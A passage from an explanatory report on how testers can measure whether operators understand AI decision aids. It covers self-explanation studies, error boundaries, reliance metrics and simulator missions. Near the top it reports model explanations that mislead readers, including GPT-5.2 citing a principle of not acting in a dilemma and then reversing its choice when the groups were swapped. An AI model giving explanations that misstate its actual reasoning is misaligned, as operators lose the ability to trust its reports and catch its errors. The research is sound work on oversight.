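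Explanations improved accuracy for all 18 models in the study, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. That share averaged 43% for diabetes records but only 6% for moral dilemmas, so a good result on one kind of decision is weak evidence about another.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men.

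An operator who reads hundreds of explanations will meet many misleading ones, and an average gain does not show which ones they are. The misleading explanations did not mainly involve facts that a model might have an incentive to hide. When models predicted income, their explanations were more often misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models struggled to put into words how they used the most relevant facts.

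Some of the errors came from randomness in the models' answers rather than from the explanations. A model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. For one of the Qwen models, even a predictor who knew its most common answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

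Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly better with the original explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In the other four families, the difference was 1.7 to 3.0 points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

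The advantage is consistent but small. Substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain, almost the same proportion as in Hong and Roth's experiment, even though the tasks and models were different. A rationale can therefore help people predict an aid's behavior without containing much that only the aid could have supplied. The shared part may still be informative, since an outside model that reaches the same answer may well have inferred the real reasons, just as one doctor can often work out why another ordered a test.

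The models in these tests had no obvious reason to misreport their reasoning. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would be as informative if a model were trying to conceal something.

### Can a machine stand in for the operator?

Language models made most of the predictions in these experiments. They cost little to use and don't get tired, but an aid's explanations are meant for operators, who may interpret them differently than a language model does.

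Hong and Roth's earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models as predictors. Explanations helped both, partly by correcting a tendency to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. How much they helped depended on who was predicting and how the researchers had written the follow-up questions. The human participants also became more confident, which is good only if their confidence rises less when an explanation misleads them. Testers should therefore record confidence for every case.

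Chen and colleagues tested whether language models and people make the same judgements, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When inferring a model's yes-or-no answers from its explanations, GPT-4's agreement with people (0.49) was about the same as people's agreement with one another (0.50). GPT-3's agreement with people was lower, at 0.34. In the later study of summaries and medical advice, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people was again close to the human level. These judgements were all about what an explanation implies or whether a text contains a piece of information, so agreement on them doesn't show that a language model would predict an AI aid's behaviour with the same accuracy as an operator.

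Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, directly compared the accuracy of a small machine-learning program with that of people. They trained the program on the information that people would see in an experiment, then tested it on new cases. One task was to predict an AI's output, and the human results for it came from Hase and Bansal's experiment. The other was to say whether the AI's output would rise if one feature of the input increased, and for this task the researchers recruited 20 people for each kind of explanation. The table shows the program's accuracy after 16 training examples.

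| Task | Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Predict the output | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Predict the output | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Predict the effect of a change | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

The program ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, but it was far more accurate. On the first task, LIME improved both by about 11 or 12 points, so the program predicted the benefit to people well. On the second, LIME improved the program by 39 points and people by 21. The program learned how to use LIME from a handful of examples, but some participants never worked it out.

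The ranking is also uncertain, because the human averages on the first task have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so people's true order could be different. The researchers advise paying attention only to large differences between the program's scores, and they intend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people. A hospital could use it to discard an explanation from which even a well-trained program learns nothing, but the program's score of 94% doesn't mean that doctors would be right 94% of the time.

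Language models can also differ from one another as predictors. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, step-by-step reasoning still helped most, with a gain of 17.9 points for Llama, but the gain from quoting the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Given that sentence, the two predictors gave the same answer only 29% of the time. Neither model's result shows how much the quoted sentence would help a person.

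*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers are tempted to use language models anyway. It compares methods that explain a text classifier through broad concepts extracted from its internal activity. Running 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the predictor cost about seven dollars. Two other language models, tested on a smaller set, produced much the same ranking of the methods. The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that tests with people would produce that ranking.

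Their results also suggest that a machine may predict well without using the explanations. When the classifier's categories had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini seems to have worked out the right category without using them, like the operator who always predicts the true answer. When the researchers renamed the categories "Class_0" and so on, explanations clearly helped. A tester who uses a language model as a predictor can also rename the categories, but doctors will see the real names at work, so a test for doctors should include them.

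### Testing a rationale on operators

A hospital can adapt the design used by Mayne and colleagues to test whether the readmission aid's written rationales help doctors predict its ratings. Each doctor sees one patient's record and the aid's rating, then predicts the rating of a second patient whose record differs in one or two respects. The tester divides the doctors into three groups. The first sees no rationale, the second sees the aid's own, and the third sees one that a different language model wrote for the same rating.

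The tester should run the aid several times on each patient beforehand and report separately on patients whose rating keeps changing. The aid should also receive the same instructions as on the ward, because asking a language model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes. The change in the record should alter the rating for half of the pairs, as in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test.

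Suppose doctors predict 60% of the aid's ratings correctly without rationales, 74% with the aid's own rationales, and 72% with another model's guesses at the reasons. The aid's rationales then help by 14 points, but only 2 of these depend on the aid having written them, and in a small study 2 points could easily be chance. The 14-point gain is enough if the hospital only wants doctors to anticipate the ratings. But because the other model's guesses helped almost as much, there is reason for caution about relying on the rationales to find out why the aid rated a patient wrongly.

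The tester should also look for patients whose ratings the first group mostly predicted correctly but the second group mostly got wrong. A rationale that misleads doctors in this way could be used in the next training session, where they can compare it with what the aid did when the record changed.

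## Reading understanding from when operators accept or override advice

A doctor who correctly predicts that the readmission aid will rate an elderly patient as low-risk must still decide whether to follow the rating. Her decision is what affects the patient, and a hospital can log it without asking her anything. If she overrides the aid when it errs and accepts its advice otherwise, she appears to know when it fails. But operators accept and override advice for many reasons, only some of which depend on how well they understand the aid.

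### The error boundary as a function

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary as a function, *f*. The aid receives an input *x*, such as a patient's record, and gives the advice *h(x)*. The function assigns T (true) to the input if the advice is right and F (false) if it is wrong:

*f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {T, F}

The operator's mental model is another function, *m*, which assigns T to the cases where she trusts the aid and F to the rest:

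*m* : *x′* → {T, F}

Here *x′* are the features of the case that the operator can see, which may differ from those the aid uses. Where *m* and *f* differ, she can make one of two errors.

| | She trusts the aid (*m* = T) | She does not (*m* = F) |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is right (*f* = T) | Correct acceptance | False override |
| The aid is wrong (*f* = F) | False acceptance | Correct override |

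A false acceptance is one instance of over-reliance, and a false override is one instance of under-reliance. An update can cause both kinds of error by changing *f* while the operator's *m* stays the same.

This version of *m* is binary. Bansal and colleagues mention a fuller version that gives the probability that the aid is right and also depends on the aid's output and stated confidence.

An error boundary can be simple or complicated. Suppose an aid errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. Its boundary is (old and high) or (young and low). Each bracketed part is a conjunction and each condition inside it is a literal, so this boundary has two conjunctions of two literals each. An aid that errs only on older patients with high blood pressure has a simpler boundary, which should be easier to learn.

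### A game about when to trust Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game set on a factory line. Players had to say whether each passing object was defective, and the objects varied in shape, size and colour. An AI aid called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it or click a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer, and they then saw the result of their choice. The rule for which objects were defective was random and not meant to be learned, so players could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Each condition had 25 workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

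Accepting right advice earned a player 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost her 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. If Marvin has a probability *p* of being right about an object, accepting its advice earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.8. A player who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore accept only when she thinks Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. If she thinks the chance is 75%, she should override the advice even though she believes it is probably correct.

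The threshold depends on the payoffs. If right advice gains *G*, wrong advice loses *L* and checking costs *c*, an operator who thinks the advice has a chance *p* of being right should accept it when *p* is greater than (*L* − *c*) ÷ (*G* + *L*). If checking cost 2 cents in Marvin's game, the threshold would fall to 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and a player who thought the chance was 75% should now accept, even though her belief about Marvin hadn't changed.

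### What a wrong belief costs

In a hypothetical run of 100 objects, 20 are small circles. Marvin is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Ten of the small circles are red, and 40 of the 100 objects are small.

| What the player believes | Objects accepted | False acceptances | False overrides | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin errs on small circles | 80 | 0 | 0 | $3.20 |
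| Marvin errs only on small red circles | 90 | 10 | 0 | $1.60 |
| Marvin errs on all small shapes | 60 | 0 | 20 | $2.40 |
| Marvin is always right | 100 | 20 | 0 | $0.00 |

Bansal and colleagues call a mental model over-fitted if it leaves out some of the cases where the aid errs, like the belief that the aid errs on small red circles. They call it over-generalised if it includes cases where the aid is right, like the belief that the aid errs on all small shapes.

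In this run, the over-fitted model is right on 90 objects and the over-generalised one on only 80, but the over-generalised one earns more because each false acceptance costs 16 cents, while each false override gives up only the 4 cents the player could have earned. A tester who scores operators by money or harm will therefore rank them differently from one who counts how often *m* matches *f*. Someone who wants to know what to teach needs separate counts of false acceptances and false overrides.

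The number of objects a player accepts is, by itself, weak evidence of how well she understands the AI. A player who accepted 80 objects at random would accept as many as a player with the correct mental model. On average, 64 of those acceptances would be right and 16 wrong, and she would earn nothing.

### What players learned

On average, players' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. Bansal and colleagues describe one worker whose version of Marvin erred on small circles. She first learned to override its advice on small red circles, then lost money by accepting its advice on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and made far fewer mistakes after about round 45. The researchers inferred her beliefs at each stage from her clicks, since the game included no questions about them.

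Players earned more when the boundary had one conjunction than when it had two. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to rule out. For a given number of features, they earned more when the boundary had more literals, and Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. A tester who repeats this comparison should keep the aid's overall accuracy constant. Otherwise, players could earn more simply because the aid errs less often, since a more specific formula normally covers fewer objects.

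The researchers also made the boundary only partly reliable. In two conditions, Marvin was always right outside the boundary but wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. Players still improved over time, but they were slower to trust Marvin when the boundary was less reliable. The 70% condition had more rounds in which fewer than half of the players accepted Marvin's advice even though it was right.

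Some of those overrides may have been sensible. Inside that boundary Marvin was right 30% of the time, so accepting its advice would lose 10 cents on average. A player who knew the boundary perfectly would override Marvin on every object inside it, including those Marvin got right.

In the last condition, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it. Players hardly improved, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to half. This suggests that errors on both sides make a boundary much harder to learn, but the payoffs could also explain the result. Outside the boundary Marvin was right 85% of the time, just above the 80% threshold, so accepting earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. Players who understood where Marvin was likely to be wrong, but disliked losing 16 cents, therefore had little reason to accept any advice.

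### How far the game resembles work

Bansal and colleagues removed the results of workers whose scores fell in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were not trying. That left about 19 of every 25, so the learning curves describe the more successful workers. Some of the excluded workers may have tried to learn the boundary and failed, and these are the people it is most important for an operator test to identify.

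Players also found out the result of every choice immediately. The doctor has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient comes back, and if she enrols him in the follow-up programme, she will never know whether he would have come back without it. This feedback may matter a good deal. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, compared the performance of people and AI together with that of the better of the two alone. It found tentative evidence that the combination did better by this measure in studies where participants learned how their decisions had turned out.

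The game also required no expertise, because the compute button always gave the right answer. A doctor who overrides the aid must rely on her own judgement, which may be worse than the aid's. However, as in prediction tests on unfamiliar tasks, players could not succeed by using their own knowledge.

Where people do bring skill to the task, their choices are harder to interpret. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied novices learning to diagnose cancer, some of whom had AI help during training. Those who had help were later better at telling right AI recommendations from wrong ones, although one comparison depended on how confident the AI had to be for a case to count as malignant. At a 95% cutoff, they departed from wrong AI classifications significantly more often than the other novices, but at another cutoff there was no difference. The researchers take the results as evidence of better mental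 models. But AI help in training also improved how well the novices' confidence matched their accuracy when they worked alone, so they may have learned more about cancer than about the AI.

### Why the same override can mean different things

Suppose the readmission aid rates an 80-year-old man as low-risk and four doctors override it. The first knows that the aid errs on elderly patients. The second has noticed his swollen ankles and would have enrolled him whatever the aid advised. The third thinks the aid is probably right, but overrides it because she considers a missed readmission much worse than an unnecessary place on the programme. The fourth overrides almost every low rating out of habit. The hospital's log records four correct overrides, but only the first doctor's was based on knowledge of the aid's error boundary.

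Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to describe part of this mixture by distinguishing a person's mental models of the domain, of how the AI processes information, and of where her abilities and the AI's complement each other. The doctor who saw the swollen ankles was using her model of the domain. Holstein and Satzger's framework is theoretical and does not cover differences in caution. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, include such differences among the influences on whether people accept AI recommendations. Neither paper measures how much each factor contributes.

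Operators can also become more or less willing to accept advice without any change in what they know about the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with two AI teammates. When one AI agreed with a person's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, people failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Someone watching only the AI with the right answer might conclude that people underestimated it, when they may have rejected its answer because they and the other AI outnumbered it two to one.

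People who understand an AI system better are not always better at overriding its mistakes. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) compared people with different mental models of an AI writing assistant. Those with a structural model, meaning an understanding of how the system works inside, did not consistently correct its wrong suggestions. If anything, they accepted them more readily, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. A tester who judged understanding from acceptances alone might have ranked these participants below people who knew less about the system. The participants with a structural model may also have known how the assistant worked without knowing when it erred.

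### Separating skill and caution

The simplest improvement is to record the operator's own answer before she sees the advice. If she and the aid both judge a patient to be low-risk, her acceptance is no evidence about her model of the aid. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses two ratios, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that leave such cases out. The first is how often she switches to the aid's answer when hers was wrong and the aid's is right, so a doctor who switches in 12 of 20 such cases scores 60%. The second is how often she keeps her answer when it was right and the aid's is wrong, so if she does this in 15 of 20 such cases, she scores 75%.

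Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's could change how they use its advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start, and the two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of loss in AI-assisted decisions. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which the person follows its recommendation. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

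Suppose two doctors each disagree with an aid about 100 patients, the aid is right about 60 of them, and the records contain enough information to tell which 60. Dr Adams follows the aid 60 times, but it is wrong in 20 of those cases, so she makes 60 correct decisions, the same number as if she had always followed it. Her reliance level is exactly right, because she follows the aid as often as it is correct, so all of her loss is discrimination loss. Dr Baker follows the aid 90 times, including all 60 times it is right, and makes 70 correct decisions. She over-relies, but she could not have done better while following the aid 90 times, so all of her loss is reliance loss.

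Guo and colleagues applied this method to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a later experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main calculation makes this loss look large because it compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who can match every question to its answer in the data. But Guo and colleagues report that a less demanding comparison supported the same conclusions.

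*Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar separation using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise. It treats right advice as the signal. The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. After converting both rates into standard deviations on a bell curve (*z*), a tester can calculate:

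- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A negative *c* means that the person tends to accept advice, and a positive one that she tends to reject it.

Suppose one player accepts 84% of Marvin's right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, while another accepts 50% and 16%. They tell right advice from wrong equally well (both have a *d′* of about 1) and differ only in how readily they accept advice (their biases are −0.5 and +0.5). In the run of 100 objects, the first would accept Marvin's advice about 77 times and the second about 43 times, yet each would earn about $1.09.

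According to *Beyond AI advice*, when payoffs penalize all mistakes equally, a tendency to accept advice improves results if the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them if it is less accurate.

None of these measures fully isolates the operator's model of the aid. A doctor who is good at recognizing frail patients will reject wrong advice about them and get a high *d′*, even if she knows nothing about the aid. To separate her skill from her understanding of the aid, the tester also needs to measure how well she does alone and what she expects of the aid.

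### Item response models

Item response theory, which examiners use to score tests, separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty, *a* − *d*. The logistic curve, a common way to convert this difference into a probability, gives a 50% chance for a difference of 0 and about 80% for a difference of 1.4.

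*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to people's beliefs. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the actual scores. The model gives each participant separate values of perceived ability and perceived difficulty for herself and for the other player. It can therefore represent someone who finds a question hard but expects it to be easy for the AI.

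Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than they did, and another person to score 0.8 points more. With feedback, estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. The systems were language models from before 2023, so people today may start with different expectations.

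Kelly and colleagues then compared versions of the model to see how participants' beliefs were organised. A version with a separate ability for each subject predicted later estimates better than one with a single ability, so participants had noticed that the AI had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated across subjects than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar. When they learned that the less accurate AI was worse than they had thought, they over-generalised, in Bansal and colleagues' terms, and lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including video games and mathematics, where they had been underestimating it.

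After 16 rounds of feedback, participants' estimates for each subject still had not reached the AI's true scores. This is less surprising given that players of Marvin's game hardly improved when errors fell on both sides of the boundary. The AI here similarly got some questions right and some wrong in every subject.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used an item response model on data from 667 people working on reasoning tasks to separate their ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that treating these as two abilities improved the model's predictions by about five standard errors. People who gained more from AI on problems it could solve also tended to gain more on problems it could not (correlation 0.80), so they were probably doing more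 than copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring what others know did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. This fits the idea that a good mental model of the AI helps. However, the ability to work with AI also includes asking clear questions and checking answers, so their measure is broader than knowledge of the error boundary.

Kelly and colleagues measured participants' beliefs about the AI but didn't ask them to accept or override anything, while Riedl and Weidmann measured performance but not what participants expected of the AI. A test for operators could combine both. The doctor would judge some patients alone, estimate the aid's accuracy on several types of patient, and then make decisions with its advice. The tester could then check whether her overrides follow from what she believes about the aid and about herself.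 Her acceptances alone may not show whether she has a low opinion of the aid or is very cautious, because either can produce the same data.

### Asking for the probability that the AI is right

A tester can examine the belief behind an operator's decision directly by asking the operator how likely the aid is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

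Two measures score these estimates. Expected calibration error groups the estimates into bins, such as those between 80% and 90%, and averages the gap between the stated probability and the AI's actual accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more estimates. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

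The run of 100 objects shows why a tester needs both calibration error and AUC. A player who says "80%" for every object has a calibration error of zero, because Marvin is right 80% of the time, but her AUC is 0.5 because she can't tell where it errs. A second player says "85%" for small circles and "95%" for everything else. Her AUC is 1, because she ranks every wrong answer below every right one. But 85% is above the threshold for accepting, so she accepts everything and earns nothing. The first player needs to learn that Marvin errs on small circles, and the second needs to learn how often.

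With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' AUC was only about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses in which the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were not. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Marvin's players could benefit from knowing when it was wrong because the compute button gave them the right answer. An operator with no better source of answers may know the error boundary well and still be unable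 to use it.

People may also choose in ways that don't follow from the probabilities they state. Fogliato and colleagues asked participants for the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and for a yes-or-no prediction, and found no uniform link between the two. In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, participants did better on the probabilities than on the yes-or-no predictions. A test that collected only the predictions would have underestimated what participants knew.

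Changing the payoffs can show whether an operator acts on her stated belief. A player who says Marvin has a 70% chance of being right about an object should override it when a mistake costs 16 cents. She should accept its advice when a mistake costs only 4 cents, because the threshold for accepting falls to 50%. A player who overrides in both cases may be very cautious or may not believe the 70% figure. A player who accepts in both cases has either ignored the cost or trusts Marvin more than she says.

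## Using errors in simulated missions as evidence of a wrong mental model

An operator might use the vehicle aid for a year before an intelligence report contradicts one of its recommendations. If she accepts that recommendation and loses the vehicle, the log will show only a single false acceptance, and she may not remember her reasoning by the time anyone asks. In a simulator, the tester can introduce such a report on the first morning without risking a real vehicle. The software records every screen the operator opens and every button she presses, and the next operator can fly the same mission.

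The tester sees only the operator's error in the simulator. A false belief about the aid could have caused it, but so could fatigue or a badly placed warning. Researchers who study pilots faced this problem well before today's AI aids.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

An airliner's automation has many modes, each with its own rules. For example, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, holds a chosen speed in some modes but not in others. Pilots can therefore suffer from mode confusion. Under the definition Rosenkrans (2008) quotes, this means the crew either think the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in or do not fully understand what it does in its current mode.

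Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, is a standard example. A radio altimeter failed, the autothrottle switched to a mode that did not manage airspeed, and the crew did not notice the speed falling. Dekker (2023) criticizes a design in which one part of the automation could be trying to land the plane using corrupted data while another part was still flying it. He also argues that the industry's training standards do not help crews form an appropriate mental model of the automation or of how subtle failures affect it.

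Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, use "divergence" to mean a gap, large enough to affect the outcome, between the state the operator assumes the system is in and its actual state. They analyzed eleven accidents that involved mode confusion, eight of which involved the autothrottle. Accident investigators have to infer what the crew believed from the wreckage and recordings, but researchers using a simulator can introduce the problem deliberately and question the pilot afterwards.

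Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens used this method in an experiment published in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, with several planted automation problems. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions and eye movements and tested their knowledge of the modes. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe one of the events. During cruise, the researchers put the plane into a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it does not begin its planned descent. A pilot who understood this would switch to another mode, VNAV PTH, before the point where the descent should start.

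Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it. Many of those who missed the descent were surprised and did not understand why the plane had stayed level.

A log of the pilots' actions would show 16 identical errors, but eye tracking showed that nine of the pilots had looked at the label and seven apparently had not. Those seven may have known what VNAV ALT does. The other nine errors are also ambiguous, because Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots' minds wander while their eyes rest on an instrument, and that people can look straight at something unexpected without seeing it. The researchers therefore also asked the pilots how each of the VNAV modes behaves. They concluded that gaps in the pilots' understanding and hard-to-observe automation had both contributed to the monitoring failures.

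Each cause needs a different remedy. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk about Boeing's research on mode awareness, lists separate recommendations for teaching pilots about the flight management system, training them to monitor it, redesigning its interface and redesigning its functions. A lesson on VNAV ALT would not help a pilot who knows the mode but never looks at the label. Sarter and Woods (2000), who report another full-mission simulation in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, warn that a lack of mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem. When 16 of 20 experienced operators make the same error, the tester should suspect the display and the training before the individuals.

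### Staging a mission around one belief

A tester can apply the same approach to an AI decision aid:

1. Choose one statement from the reference description.
2. Build an event in which an operator who believes the statement would act differently from one who believes the opposite.
3. Log what the operator does, including what she opens and when.
4. Ask her about the decision immediately.
5. Change the event and run it again.

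One example is the statement that the vehicle aid does not receive intelligence reports. In the test mission, Plan A sends a vehicle along a river road and is clearly better than Plan B on travel time, fuel and discoverability. Just before the aid's recommendation appears, a report arrives of an ambush on that road. An operator who knows that the aid does not receive the reports should choose Plan B. An operator who thinks it does may assume that it recommends Plan A even after accounting for the ambush.

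The event works only if the right action is indisputable. If the report described the road as "possibly unsafe", a well-informed operator might reasonably take the risk. For this reason, *From Use to Oversight*, the experiment with an AI writing assistant, planted spelling and grammatical errors in the assistant's suggestions. Such errors are clear and easy to fix, whereas participants could have disagreed about whether a sentence had the wrong tone for a job application.

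When the operator commits to a plan, the tester can pause the mission and ask why she chose it, then what information the plan took into account. The tester should also pause some missions in which she chose correctly. Otherwise she will learn that a pause means a mistake, and she may invent a better reason than the one she had. Questions after correct choices can also reveal that she chose correctly for a reason unrelated to the AI's reasoning, such as a dislike of river roads.

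Variations on the mission show how far the error extends. In one, the report might say that a bridge on Plan B's route has reopened, which makes Plan B faster. If an operator accepts Plan A here too, underestimating the danger of an ambush cannot be the whole explanation. In another, the ambush is on Plan B's road, so accepting Plan A is correct. Without missions like this, an operator could pass the test by rejecting the aid's plan whenever a report arrives.

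### Other causes of the same error

The table lists rival explanations for accepting Plan A in the ambush mission.

| Cause | What may have happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She meant to click Plan B | Ask which plan she chose, before showing her the result |
| Workload | She had no time to connect the report with the route | Repeat the mission with more time and fewer other tasks |
| Not seeing the display | The report appeared while she was looking at the map | Use eye tracking, or have her read each report aloud |
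| A different goal | She thought speed mattered more than losing a vehicle | Ask what she was trying to achieve, and repeat with the priorities stated |
| Poor skill | She could not tell that the ambush was on Plan A's route | Have her plan a similar mission without the aid |
| Unrealistic simulator | She took a risk she would not take with a real vehicle | Ask what she would do in the field, and repeat in a more realistic exercise |

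None of these checks is perfect. If an operator reads the ambush report aloud and then accepts Plan A, the tester knows that she didn't overlook the report. But reading every report aloud makes the reports more noticeable than they would be at work, so an operator who overlooks them in the field might pass the test. Mumaw and Billman suggest using remarks that operators already make on the job, such as pilots telling each other when a mode changes.

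To check for poor skill, a tester can vary how much the automation does. In Casner (2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at different levels of automation while researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among pilots who said they seldom practised. In the vehicle task, if an operator avoids the ambush when she plans alone but accepts the ambush road when the aid recommends it, she can evidently read the map. The aid's recommendation has changed her decision. She may think the aid has read the report, or she may have stopped checking because the aid is usually right. The tester has to use the questions after the mission to find out which.

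People who understand an AI better can make more errors with it, as they did in *From Use to Oversight*. In the project's pilot study, with eight people, 22% of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned only how to use the assistant contained errors, compared with 11% for those who also knew how it worked. In the main study, with 48 people, those who knew how it worked had the higher error rate, which shows that a small trial can mislead.

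### How much an error should change the tester's mind

After the checks, the tester will still have some doubt about why an operator erred. The tester can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an error should raise the suspicion that the operator's mental model is wrong.

In a hypothetical group of 100 operators, 20 wrongly believe that the vehicle aid reads intelligence reports. Operators with this mismatch make the error in 60% of ambush missions, and those without it in 15%, for the reasons in the table. In the first mission, 12 of the 20 mistaken operators and 12 of the other 80 make the error by accepting Plan A. The probability that an operator has the mismatch therefore rises from 20% before the mission to 50% for those who made the error.

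For repeated errors, it is easier to work with odds. Each error multiplies the odds of a mismatch by the same ratio:

new odds = old odds × (0.60 ÷ 0.15) = old odds × 4

The odds of a mismatch start at 1 to 4. They rise to 1 to 1 after one error, 4 to 1 after two and 16 to 1 after three, or probabilities of 50%, 80% and 94%. Each correct action multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.47, so an operator who errs once and then chooses correctly has a 32% probability of a mismatch.

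This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that among operators with the same belief, someone who has erred once is no more likely than the others to err again. Persistent overload would break this assumption. Suppose that 20 of the 80 operators without the mismatch are overloaded for the whole session and make the error 60% of the time, while the other 60 never make it. The average error rate among the 80 is still 15%, but the overloaded operators err as often as those with the mismatch.

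| Errors in a row | Probability of mismatch if errors are independent | Probability if some operators are overloaded throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% |

In the overloaded group, the second and third errors add no further evidence of a wrong mental model. The tester would learn more from one mission with a lighter workload than from ten more at the same pace.

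The operator's answer to a question can also be stronger evidence of a wrong mental model than another error. If 80% of operators with the wrong model say after an error that the aid had considered the report, and only 10% of the others say so, that answer multiplies the odds of a wrong model by 8. This raises the probability from 50% after a single error to 89%. The 10% allows for operators who overlooked the report and would rather blame the aid than admit it.

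All of these figures need evidence. The tester could estimate the 20% by interviewing similar operators. To estimate the error rates, the tester could brief one group of volunteers correctly, falsely tell another that the aid reads intelligence reports, and run both groups through the mission. The tester would then correct the false briefing. If the two groups make the error equally often, the mission cannot detect this mismatch and needs a new design.

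### Inferring beliefs from a series of actions

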